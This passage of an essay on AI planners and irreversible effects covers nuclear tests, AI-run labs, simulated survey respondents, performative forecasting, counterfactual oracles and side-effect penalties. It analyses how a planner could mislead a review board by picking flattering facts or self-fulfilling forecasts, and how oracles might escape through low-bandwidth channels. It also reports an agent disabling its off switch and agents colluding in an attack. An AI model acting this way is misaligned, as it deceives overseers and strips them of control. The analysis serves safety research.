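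Trinity also had side effects that the ignition calculation didn't cover. Fallout drifted over ranches and villages whose residents had received no warning because secrecy took priority. The physicists had foreseen fallout and posted monitors, and the army had prepared for an evacuation but never ordered one.

### Starfish Prime

On July 9, 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, partly to learn what such an explosion would do. The test, called Starfish Prime, knocked out some streetlights in Hawaii, more than 1,400 kilometres away. It also released huge numbers of fast electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field trapped, forming an artificial radiation belt.

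Satellites then flew through the belt on every orbit. Within months, radiation had damaged or disabled at least six of them, including Ariel 1, Britain's first satellite. Telstar 1, which relayed the first live television across the Atlantic, went into orbit the day after the explosion and failed permanently in early 1963. Soviet tests that autumn had added more electrons, so Starfish Prime was not the only cause of Telstar's failure. Some of the electrons from Starfish Prime remained in orbit for years.

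The physicist Nicholas Christofilos had predicted such a belt in the late 1950s, and the United States confirmed the effect in 1958 with Operation Argus, a series of three small explosions over the South Atlantic. When astronomers protested before the 1962 test, American officials replied that any disturbance would be minor and brief.

Its strength and duration were much harder to predict. Starfish Prime was over 800 times as powerful as each Argus bomb, which yielded less than two kilotons, and it injected its electrons into a different part of the magnetic field. The Argus tests had confirmed that the mechanism worked, but not how it would scale. The planners of Starfish Prime needed an actual value to say how long satellites would be at risk, whereas Trinity's physicists had only needed to know that a number stayed below a threshold.

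The test's planners could also have used a pessimistic bound, by assuming that Earth's magnetic field would trap a large share of the electrons and hold them for years. This would have shown that they couldn't rule out damage to other countries' satellites, which was a reason to postpone the test or choose a lower altitude. The electrons did eventually disappear, but that did not bring the dead satellites back into operation.

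### Laboratories that AI systems direct

Cohen and colleagues compare safe exploration with raising children. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck. A good laboratory does the same for experiments, so that someone can throw away a failed mixture and start again with a clean plate.

In an AI-directed laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the results to choose the next one. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported results from such a system, in which the language model GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo's robots. The aim was to make a protein more cheaply in a liquid that contains the working parts of cells but no living cells. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The best one cut the cost of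 the protein by about 40% compared with the previous best published result.

People chose the goal, set up the laboratory, prepared and loaded the materials, and helped improve the procedures, but they did not have to approve each of the 36,000 recipes. A program checked each design before it ran, mainly to make sure that the robots could physically carry it out rather than to judge whether anyone should. The companies have an interest in presenting the system well, and they demonstrated it on one protein in one kind of mixture.

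The light supervision seems reasonable for this task. If 1% of the mixtures had failed completely, the laboratory would have lost about 360 mixtures and the materials in them. On a hospital ward, the same number of failures would affect 360 patients. The rate of exploration that makes such a laboratory productive is tolerable because almost nothing that happens in a plate can affect people outside the laboratory.

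### Contained experiments and releases

An experiment is *contained* if the experimenter can end it and dispose of everything it has changed. It is a *release* if something from it enters an environment shared with other people or living things, and the experimenter can't be sure of recovering it. By this definition, Starfish Prime was a release even though it took place in empty space, and Trinity was one because of its fallout.

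An experiment done in a laboratory can still have irreversible effects outside it. In 1978, a year after the last natural case of smallpox, Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham's medical school, caught the disease and died. Investigators never agreed on how the virus had reached her. Knowledge can also leave the laboratory. If an experiment shows how to make a virus spread more easily, burning the samples still leaves the method in the memories or files of those who ran it.

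What a substance or organism does after its release matters as much as how much is released. If a planner tests a new disinfectant by pouring ten litres into a hospital's drains, the amount will never exceed ten litres, and the disinfectant will become more dilute as it spreads. If the planner releases a thousand virus particles that attack bacteria, and their number doubles every day, there will be about a trillion after a month. The planner can limit the amount of disinfectant by adding no more, but by then it can't control the number of viruses.

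The hospital planner could test the disinfectant on pieces of steel in a laboratory, then in an empty ward, and only then consider an occupied one. Each stage can expose a danger before it does much harm. But a stage reveals only the dangers that appear at its own scale, so the earlier Argus tests didn't reveal all the dangers of Starfish Prime. Rare harms also need many trials to detect. If each use of the disinfectant had a 1% chance of causing serious harm, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 300 uses. The planner can run 300 trials on pieces of steel in an afternoon. But no planner can run 300 independent trials of a virus in a region's only water system, because the first trial changes the water for all the rest.

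## Simulating, predicting and presenting a plan

The planner could model the virus on a computer instead of releasing it into a region's water pipes. It may already have the data it needs, and it can run the calculation without any patient or nurse knowing. Whether this makes the inquiry passive depends on what the planner computes and who reads the result.

### Whether computation is passive

Computation takes electricity and machines. If the planner runs a model of infections for a week on 1,000 processors that draw one kilowatt each, it uses 168,000 kilowatt-hours, enough to supply 48 homes for a year at 3,500 kilowatt-hours each. The authority can limit this ordinary cost with a budget. Computation becomes a serious concern if the planner can acquire more computers on its own, as in Bostrom's paperclip example, or if it runs on a hospital's server and delays laboratory results.

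A more philosophical objection is that every act changes the future in small ways that nobody can predict. A computer's processors, for example, warm the air around them. If that disturbance doubled in size every day, it would be about a billion times larger after a month, and it might eventually change a storm's path. But the calculation is as likely to make the storm miss a town as hit it, and leaving the computer off would have unpredictable consequences too. The objection shows only that strict passivity is impossible for anything that exists, which is no reason to prefer one act to another. This excuses only effects whose direction nobody could foresee, not effects that the planner failed to look for.

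Bostrom raises a more troubling possibility, which he calls *mind crime*. A superintelligence might simulate human minds in great detail to study human psychology, expose them to various situations, and delete them once it had its answer. If the simulations were conscious, this could wrong them as it would wrong people. Suppose the hospital planner simulates a ward of 20 patients 10,000 times to find out how patients cope with isolation, creating 200,000 simulated patients in total. If there is a one in a thousand chance that such simulations can suffer, the expected number of sufferers is 200, but the actual number would probably be either zero or all 200,000, because they all run on the same kind of program.

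This objection is serious because the harm would happen entirely within the inquiry, where the board can't see it, and a veto would come too late. The likelihood of harm depends on the unsettled question of which computations can have experiences. A model that records only where each patient sleeps and whether they are infected has no plausible claim to moral standing, while a working copy of a human brain would have a strong one. The simple model may be enough to predict infection rates, but the danger grows when the planner wants a simulation to react as a particular person would.

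### Simulated people instead of interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours on their life stories and views on society. The participants also answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. To simulate a person, the researchers gave a language model that person's interview or survey answers and instructed it to respond as that person would. They withheld the answers it had to predict.

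People do not always give the same answers twice, so the participants repeated the tasks two weeks later. Stanford HAI's *AI agents simulate 1052 individuals personalities with impressive accuracy* reports that the original simulations matched participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers. Park and colleagues have since repeated the work with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

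| How the answers were produced | Share that matched the person's first answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer every time | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic details | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best simulation therefore did 92% as well as the people themselves. Simulations given only demographic details did barely better than giving the most common answer every time.

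The simulations were much worse at predicting what people do when money is at stake. In the economic games, no version came closer to people's choices than predicting the average choice for everyone, and the interviews did not help. The simulations also exaggerated how strongly people react to an experiment. With interviews and surveys combined, the typical effect was 4.9 times too large, though the simulations ranked the five effects well (r = 0.92). The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the expected effect, so a planner that relied on such a simulation would recruit only about 1/24 of the patients it needed.

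Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got more discouraging results from 19 new studies. They built "digital twins" of people who had answered over 500 questions, then compared the twins with the same people on 164 outcomes, such as their willingness to share an article. They scored each twin's answer by how close it was to the person's, so a 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 83%. The twins scored 74.8%, simulations from demographic details alone scored 74.6%, and random answers scored 62.9%. The correlation between twins and people averaged only 0.20.

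The twins' average answer to a question differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins' average is about as accurate as asking ten people. On such questions, the planner might learn as much from asking ten randomly chosen nurses as from simulating the whole nursing staff.

The two projects used different questions, models and scores, so their accuracy figures are not comparable. Some of the twins' problems may also be disappearing. Peng and colleagues found that twins relied heavily on stereotypes. In newer tests by Park and colleagues, simulations built from interviews and surveys matched the actual person more often than they matched a prediction based on demographic details.

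Accuracy also depends on the type of question. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia and Sharma (2026) built simulations from people's survey answers before 2023 and tested them on later answers from the same people. The simulations reproduced the distribution of answers across a group better than they predicted individuals' answers, and they did worst on subjective questions and rare responses. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a newer method that could predict new people's responses about new products, but the evidence covers only questions about prices.

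Simulated nurses are most useful to the planner for testing a questionnaire before real nurses see it. They are a poor substitute for the one nurse who knows about an unrecorded danger, because they tend to miss rare answers.

Simulations also don't make the inquiry passive. The interviews for the 1,052 simulations took more than 2,000 hours and may have affected the people interviewed. Afterwards, the planner can question the simulations as often as it likes without anyone hearing, but this creates a privacy problem. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews directly contain the answers to about one in ten of the survey questions they scored, and provide a basis for inferring about four in ten. A nurse who agreed to talk about her career may not have consented to a program inferring her religion.

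Simulated experiments have a different limit, which is that a simulation works out the consequences of the rules somebody put into it. If the rules make antibiotics cause infections, a million runs will all show that effect, even if in reality the infections are causing the prescriptions. The Trinity physicists could put a pessimistic bound on what they had not measured, but if nobody knows which bacteria a new virus attacks, running a simulation for longer won't reveal it.

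### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can change the world when people read it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. If a bank predicts that a customer will probably default on a loan, it may charge her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. A forecast that a road will be empty can turn out false because drivers who read it crowd onto the road.

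Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that the public's reaction to forecasts made reliable economic forecasting impossible. A forecaster who corrected for that reaction would cause a new one, and so on without end. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, gave the classic answer by proving that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome stays within limits and changes continuously with the forecast. Herbert Simon proved a similar result about elections the same year.

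Suppose the planner forecasts what share of the region's nurses will turn up at a vaccination clinic, and nurses are more willing to go if they expect their colleagues to go. If the planner publishes a forecast of *p*, the turnout is 0.2 + 0.7*p*. A forecast of 50% produces a turnout of 55%, so it is wrong. The forecast comes true only if

*p* = 0.2 + 0.7*p*

which gives 0.3*p* = 0.2, or *p* = 2/3.

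The planner could reach this figure by trial and error. If it publishes each turnout as its next forecast, the forecast rises from 50% to 55%, then to 58.5%, and each round removes 30% of the remaining gap. Perdomo and colleagues call a predictive model *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that arise once people act on its predictions. They prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model when the measure of error is well behaved and people's reactions are weak enough. Here, the reactions are weak enough if the slope is below 1, and it is 0.7.

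Trial and error can fail even when a correct forecast exists. If a forecast that a share *p* of drivers will take a road leads a share 1 − *p* to take it, only a forecast of 50% comes true. A forecaster who starts at 40% and uses each result as the next forecast will alternate between 40% and 60% forever. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, pointed out that their theorem does not rely on a forecaster reaching the correct forecast through a series of failed ones.

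The forecaster then has to calculate the right figure in advance. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that this requires knowing the whole relation between forecast and outcome, including how much people will believe the forecast. A correct figure may not exist if the outcome changes abruptly as the forecast changes. Suppose a manager sends reminders only when forecast attendance is below 60%, and 80% of nurses attend with a reminder but only 40% without one. Any forecast below 60% then leads to 80% attendance, and any other forecast leads to 40%, so no forecast comes true.

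### When several forecasts would come true

Now suppose that nurses react more strongly to what they expect the majority to do. The turnout follows an S-shaped curve:

turnout = 0.1 + 0.8(3*p*² − 2*p*³)

| Forecast | Turnout it produces |
|---|---|
| 15% | 15% |
| 30% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 73% |
| 85% | 85% |

A forecast of about 15%, 50% or 85% would come true. The 50% forecast is unstable, because a forecast of 51% produces a turnout slightly above 51% and further revisions lead up to 85%, while a forecast of 49% leads down to 15%. A planner that publishes 15% and one that publishes 85% are equally accurate, but the second gets more than five times as many nurses to the clinic. The planner chooses the outcome by choosing its forecast, and checking the forecast against the turnout would reveal nothing wrong.

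Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, worries more about this choice than about the influence itself, since people consult an oracle so that its answer will affect what they do. A capable system could learn to use the choice to bring about outcomes it prefers. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of values according to a rule fixed in advance. Suppose 40% of nurses would attend without any forecast. Under one version of the rule, and given a mild assumption about how nurses react to ranges, the oracle would report roughly 15% to 40%, where 15% is the point that repeated revision would reach. Under another version, the oracle has to include every forecast that would come true, so it would report 15% to 85%, which is impartial but of little help to a manager deciding how much vaccine to order.

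A unique self-consistent forecast doesn't guarantee honesty either. A *strictly proper scoring rule* gives the best average score only to a forecaster who reports the true probability, as long as the report doesn't affect the event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that when the report does affect the event, every such rule can reward a forecast that won't come true.

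The first clinic, where turnout is 0.2 + 0.7*p*, is an example. Suppose the planner's penalty for each nurse is the squared difference between its forecast and what she does, counting 1 if she attends and 0 if she doesn't. If it forecasts 2/3, turnout is 2/3 and the average penalty is 0.22. If it forecasts 100%, turnout is 90% and the average penalty is 0.10. The planner does better by exaggerating, because nurses are easier to predict when nearly all of them do the same thing. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to *learning* to predict people as they are.

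### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a system that gains nothing by steering. Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows.

1. People ask a question whose answer a machine can check later, such as how many nurses will attend the clinic.
2. The oracle writes its answer, which nobody sees yet.
3. A random draw decides, with a small probability, that nobody will ever read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an *erasure*.
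4. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
5. Without an erasure, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, *o*)

where F is the outcome, *o* the answer, S a proper scoring rule, and I_E equals 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. An answer that people read earns nothing whatever it leads them to do, so the oracle has no reason to manipulate them. Its best strategy is to predict what will happen if nobody reads its answer. This assumes that the oracle can't tamper with the automatic checking.

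Even when an oracle has no incentive to influence people, its answers still affect outcomes if people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained an oracle to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A forecast of 6 for a company that would have made 6 therefore raised its profit to 7.8. The oracle's error fell to zero when nobody read its answers, but not when people did. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but the oracle had no incentive to give it.

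Heitzig objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, because anyone who has read it knows they are not in the world where nobody has read it. This matters to a manager who orders vaccine based on the forecast, but it matters much less for warnings. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want to use the predictions to stop them from coming true. If the oracle correctly predicts that a ward will have an outbreak if nobody warns it, the staff can use that prediction to avoid the outbreak.

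The scoring creates another difficulty for a planner. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people test the treatment after an erasure. Likewise, to score a prediction of what a hospital programme would do, somebody has to carry out the programme after an erasure, when nobody is allowed to read the prediction. A design meant to make answers safe would then require the authority to try programmes without the prediction that was supposed to protect it. People avoid this problem only if they ask the oracle about things that will happen anyway.

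*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes training a predictor to explain a fixed body of data, with no reward or other feedback from the consequences of its answers. The predictor can then learn from past programmes without anyone running new ones. Before releasing an answer, a separate layer of software would use the predictor to estimate the harm the answer might cause, and withhold it if the risk was too high.

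Bengio and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes the kind of serious harm that requires many coordinated errors. Their proof does not cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data, or people who misuse an honest predictor. Even if the assumptions hold, a disinterested answer to a question about the clinic still changes how many nurses attend.

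### The draft plan as a message

At ratification, the judge sees a description of the plan and its predicted results, so whoever writes the description influences the verdict. Yudkowsky's Last Judge returns a single bit, but a preview gives the judge much more information than that. Suppose a planner knows 1,000 true and relevant facts about its proposal and the judge has time for ten. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose those ten, or about 78 bits. The planner could choose the ten most likely to win approval without stating anything false.

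The planner can also influence decisions by choosing between self-fulfilling forecasts. If the vaccination clinic competes with another proposal for the same money, the planner can predict a turnout of either 15% or 85%, and whichever it publishes will come true if the authority opens the clinic. The board will probably approve the clinic if the forecast is 85% and reject it if the forecast is 15%. An auditor who later compared forecasts with results would find no error in either case.

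A planner that aims only for accuracy still has an incentive to mislead the board. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) shows that an agent whose predictions guide a decision has an incentive to steer the decision-maker towards actions with more predictable results. Suppose a single-room programme has a 50% chance of preventing 400 infections, and a cleaning programme has a 90% chance of preventing 100. The rooms would prevent 200 infections on average and the cleaning 90, so the board should choose the rooms, but the planner has an incentive to favour cleaning because its result is more predictable.

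But a planner penalized for squared error expects a penalty of 0.25 if the board chooses the rooms and only 0.09 if it chooses the cleaning. The planner can therefore lower its expected penalty by claiming that the rooms have a 10% chance. The rooms then appear to prevent only 40 infections on average, so the board chooses the cleaning. Because the rooms are never built, nobody finds out that the forecast was false.

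### Remedies and the evidence for them

A planner can sway the board even if it withholds its recommendation and only lists the options with their predicted results. The planner in the last example never recommended anything, and its predictions were enough to decide the matter. Withholding the recommendation also deprives the board of the planner's judgement, which may be better than its own. As a compromise, board members could write down their own views before they see the recommendation. It could still influence them, but the written views would show who changed their mind afterwards.

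Hudson's remedy is to have several agents make predictions and score them against each other, so that one can gain only what another loses. If two honest planners both predict the results of the rooms, an outcome that is hard to predict hurts their scores equally, so neither gains by pushing the board towards the cleaning. Hudson proves that this removes the incentive to influence which action the board takes. In experiments in a toy environment, this training made predictions more accurate and could eliminate manipulation that agents had already learned.

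This remedy has the best support, but results from a toy environment are weak evidence of how a hospital board would read two competing plans. The agents also have to actually compete, unlike those that joined forces to attack Hugging Face. Two planners built on the same model may make the same mistakes, so the board would learn little from their agreement. And Hudson's proof is about forecasts, so planners working independently could still compete to write the most persuasive plan.

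A fixed format limits what a planner can express. The extreme case is the *low-bandwidth oracle* of Armstrong and O'Rourke, which may only choose from a list of answers that people consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". The oracle must care only about its next answer, or it could spread a harmful message over several harmless ones. If people think messages of up to five bits are safe, two oracles that give five bits each can together choose from 1,024 messages instead of 32, and some of those may be dangerous. This argument, which Armstrong and O'Rourke did not test on people, is about a hypothetical superintelligence that wants to escape.

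Shortening a plan is unlikely to make it neutral, since the AI system that Hackenburg and colleagues limited to human-length responses still changed people's views.

For the infection programme, the board could decide before the inquiry begins which ten outcomes every plan must report, in which units, and with how wide a range of uncertainty. The planner then can't choose ten flattering facts out of 1,000, though it can still distort the figures. The form also needs a space for dangers its designers didn't anticipate. This lets the planner choose some of what it reports, but without it the board might never hear of the most important fact in the plan.

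The authority can measure how much the format matters. It could give 100 stand-in reviewers a plan in the planner's own words and another 100 the same plan on the fixed form, assigning them at random. If 70% of the first group and 45% of the second approve, the presentation accounts for a difference of 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13. An old plan that the board has already decided on would be best, so that the test can't influence an open decision.

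## Which effects of an inquiry a later veto can undo

Suppose the board reads the infection programme on its fixed form and vetoes it. The veto undoes none of the effects that the planner's inquiry has already had. The planner's searches slowed a hospital server in March, but the delay ended when the searches did. A patient on a trial ward died of a reaction to the new treatment. Some nurses concluded from an interview that vaccination was about to become compulsory. The authority can still correct only the nurses' mistake, which it could do with a letter.

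An effect of an inquiry is *transient* if it ends by itself when the inquiry stops or soon afterwards. It is *repairable* if it lasts until somebody reverses it without placing more of a burden on the affected people than they would accept. If nobody can do that, it is *irreversible*. These classes describe how long an effect lasts, not how much it matters. The loss of ten minutes of a nurse's time to an interview is irreversible but usually trivial. A ten-second delay on a server is transient, but it could be serious if a surgeon is waiting for a blood result.

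### Secrets, organisms, trust and convictions

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exactly restoring something that an AI agent has changed on a computer. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the agent must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider can have seen the changed version or acted on it. A disclosed secret fails the last requirement, because deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it. The hospital can still change a leaked password, and a leaked inspection date stops mattering once the inspection is over, but a patient can't change her diagnosis if it leaks.

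Restoring an earlier state can also destroy what other people have done since. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the other writer's work in all four versions of the test. A program that merged the changes removed only the agent's edit, but it made no change when both had edited the same line. The test files were small and artificial, but the same problem can arise in a hospital. If a hospital changed its night rota in March for a test and then rewrote its other rotas to fit, going back to the February rota in September would discard six months of work. A repair therefore tends to destroy more work the later the veto comes.

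Repair also depends on what someone recorded beforehand, and few designers of AI agents make repair possible. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works included any way to roll back changes. Even fewer included a way to reverse effects outside the agent, such as a payment.

Releasing an organism that can multiply is usually irreversible. Health workers did eradicate smallpox, but it took a worldwide campaign of more than a decade. A substance that breaks down within a week may have only temporary effects, provided it harms nobody before then.

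Trust can recover if people keep dealing with whoever deceived them. Suppose a nurse discovers that the planner sent her a fake request, and the authority promises that it will stop. She thinks it equally likely that the planner has stopped and that it will go on faking one request in ten. If she always finds out which requests were fake, then after *n* genuine ones the probability that the deception continues is

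0.9ⁿ / (1 + 0.9ⁿ)

It takes 37 genuine requests to bring this down to 2%, or about three years at one a month. If she stops answering, she gets no further evidence and her distrust doesn't change.

Changes in belief often fade on their own, as they mostly did within months in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but this doesn't undo what people did in the meantime. A nurse who resigned because of something the planner told her will not get her job back when she changes her mind. Trying to persuade her to return to her old view is another intervention, and nobody knows exactly what she would have thought without the first one. If what the planner told her was true and relevant, there is no good reason to reverse the change in her view.

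### What the planner now knows

A later veto can erase what the planner has learned if the information is stored nowhere else. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, distinguish an agent's accumulated information from its changes to the world, and hold that it can always roll back the information by cutting text from its context, the material a language model is working from. But the planner may already have put a fact in a draft, saved it in its notes or passed it to another agent, and the board may have read it. Zhai and colleagues also count fetching a web page as leaving the world unchanged, but such requests did affect the library in North Carolina.

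A fact is much harder to remove once developers have trained the model on it. According to *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), a model that can no longer produce a fact directly can often still infer it from related ones. For example, a planner may retain the name of a patient's drug after her diagnosis has been removed, and infer the diagnosis from the drug. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that later training on harmless data can restore removed material even when the data contains none of it. If the authority wants to be able to remove patient information from the planner, it should keep patients' records out of training.

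### Classes for each way of learning

The table gives the usual class for each way of learning and the conditions that would change it.

| Way of learning | Usual effect and class | Milder if | More serious if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an offline copy | New knowledge in the planner's context: repairable | The copy contains nothing private | The planner passes on a diagnosis |
| Reading a live website | Load on the server: transient | The owner supplies a single file | The owner shuts out other readers, or a request changes a page |
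| Asking people | A reminder or a slightly changed opinion: transient | The planner asks once, in neutral words | Somebody resigns before the effect fades |
| Testing an institution | Suspicion and extra checks: repairable | The institution agreed to the test | People refuse all further contact |
| Contained experiment | Used materials: repairable | The materials were waste anyway | The experiment kills a patient, or something escapes |
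| Release | A change in a shared environment: irreversible | The substance breaks down and cannot multiply | The organism spreads to other regions |
| Simulation | Use of computers: transient | The computers were idle | The simulated patients can suffer |
| Published forecast | Changed behaviour: repairable | Nobody acts before a correction appears | People make permanent choices because of it |

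A planner could not safely look up its own actions in such a table, because the conditions of an activity matter more than its name. This is true even of software. Waghmare and Sufi's draft list sorted 536 tools for AI agents into five classes, from "no effect" to "irreversible". When one of the two researchers reviewed a selection, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the list's, and 67 were more serious than the list's. Part of the disagreement was over whether to assume that an outsider might see the change. A review by one person with an AI assistant can't establish which ratings were right.

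They also tested what happens when an agent closes a browser tab with an unsaved draft in a plain text box. Reopening the tab restored the text in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they used, but not in Safari.

### Measuring what an agent can still reach

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have tried to put a number on reversibility so that an agent can take it into account when it chooses an action. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward when it makes possible states of the world harder to reach. The penalty is

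d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where s is the current state, s′ is a *baseline* state for comparison, and S is the set of all possible states. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. If the quickest route reliably takes N steps, it equals γᴺ, where γ is 1 or slightly less. With γ = 1, only permanent losses count.

Suppose the agent could reach all ten possible states from the baseline. If it makes three of them permanently unreachable, the penalty with γ = 1 is 0.3. With γ = 0.99, a state that was one step away and is now eleven steps away adds about 0.009.

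The penalty depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the penalty also covers changes the agent didn't cause, which gives the agent a reason to prevent them. In one grid world, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it.

The baseline can instead be the state that would exist if the agent had never done anything. But in another grid world, an agent with this baseline rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and then put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer *stepwise inaction*, which asks what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent is then penalized only once for each change, so it gains nothing by reversing a good deed. To catch delayed effects, the method also projects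 both states forward, assuming the agent does nothing more.

Their clearest result comes from a world in which a box blocks the agent's way. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner and can't get it out again. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the side and could still push it back. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting position, because it ends up on the other side of the box. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, was therefore the same for both routes, and the agent took the shorter one. It scored 0, on a scale where 1 is the best behaviour. Relative reachability penalizes the shorter route more, because a box in the corner rules out many more states. With that penalty, the agent took the longer route and scored close to 1.

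### Where the measure fails

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case that the stepwise baseline misses. An agent has to open a door to leave a house, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door again. The agent receives the penalty for opening the door whatever it does next. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no reason to go back and close it. A planner whose question had started a rumour among nurses would likewise have no reason to correct the rumour.

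For this reason, they recommend comparing the present with a world in which the agent did nothing from the start. This is also the right comparison for a veto, because it compares history B, in which the planner inquires and people refuse its plan, with history A, in which nobody consulted it. But this baseline had a serious problem in the 2018 experiments. When the penalty counted only losses of reachability, as in the formula above, the agent disabled an off switch that would have stopped it before it reached its goal.

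The calculation is also practical only for tiny worlds, because it compares every state with every other. It gives every state the same weight, so losing many possible positions of a chair can outweigh losing a village's only clean well.

For a veto, the formula's most important gap is that it counts steps but ignores their cost. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that a state one step away counts as easy to reach even if that step is very costly. Suppose a hospital could replace a poisoned well within a week by spending its entire annual budget, but nobody in the region would agree to pay for it. The penalty would be small, even though the damage is irreversible by the definition used here.

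They suggest adding a term for such costs and letting people say which states matter more. *POLAR* (2026) describes a newer method that scores how reversible each action is and shows the cost of undoing it. Somebody would still have to find out whether the affected people would accept that cost, which might depend on who bears it.

### The value of waiting

Economists began to study irreversible choices in the 1970s by analyzing the development of wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the term *quasi-option value*, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. If people leave the land alone this year, they can still develop it next year, when they know more, but developing it now removes that choice, so learning more will not help.

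The authority faces such a choice if its hospitals' infections come from reservoir water and it could switch them to wells. Suppose the programme gains 100 if the groundwater is clean and loses 80 if it isn't, with equal chances. Nobody will buy a used well, so the decision is final. Building now is worth

½ × 100 − ½ × 80 = 10

The authority could instead wait a year for a survey that the neighbouring region has already ordered, which will show whether the water is clean. The delay reduces the gain by a tenth, so waiting is worth ½ × 90 = 45. An analyst who forgot about the survey would value waiting at only ½ × 90 − ½ × 80 = 5 and would recommend building at once.

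The difference between 45 and 5 is the quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula, which amounts to

E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

where B₀ and B₁ are the later benefits without and with the development, and E is an average over what people might learn. It can't be negative, for the same reason as in Good's theorem.

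Waiting is not always best. If the water had a 95% chance of being clean, building now would be worth 91 and waiting only 85.5. The survey would still add 4 to the value of waiting, but the delay would take away more than that. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, argue that an earlier dispute arose from confusing the value of learning while one waits with the overall advantage of waiting. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains how the two are related. In the original example, the value of learning is 40 and the overall advantage of waiting is 35.

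### When only acting is informative

The argument for waiting assumes that information arrives whether or not anyone acts. Fisher and Hanemann call this *independent learning*. In *dependent learning*, people can get the information only by starting the development. Fisher and Hanemann credit Freeman (*The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, 1984) and Miller and Lad (*Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, 1984) with separately pointing out that dependent learning strengthens the case for doing some development.

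Suppose the planner could drill a test borehole now. It would settle the question at once, but with probability *r* it would let polluted water into a spring that is worth 60 to a nearby village. (Any danger from the finished wells is already in the programme's figures.) The borehole is worth

½ × 100 − 60*r* = 50 − 60*r*

This is more than the 45 from waiting only if *r* is below 1/12, or about 8%. If there is no survey, the authority learns nothing by waiting, and the best alternative is to build blind, which is worth 10. The borehole is then better as long as *r* is below 2/3. At a risk of 20% the borehole is worth 38, so it is the best choice only if there is no survey. Somebody should therefore find out whether a survey is coming before anyone drills. But a planner whose objective leaves out the village will drill at any level of risk, just as it would run the pilot that harms the care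 homes.

Fisher and Hanemann think that independent learning is often the more realistic assumption. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil under the sea, but a biologist can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without clearing the forest. These examples don't show how often each case occurs, and a planner faces both.

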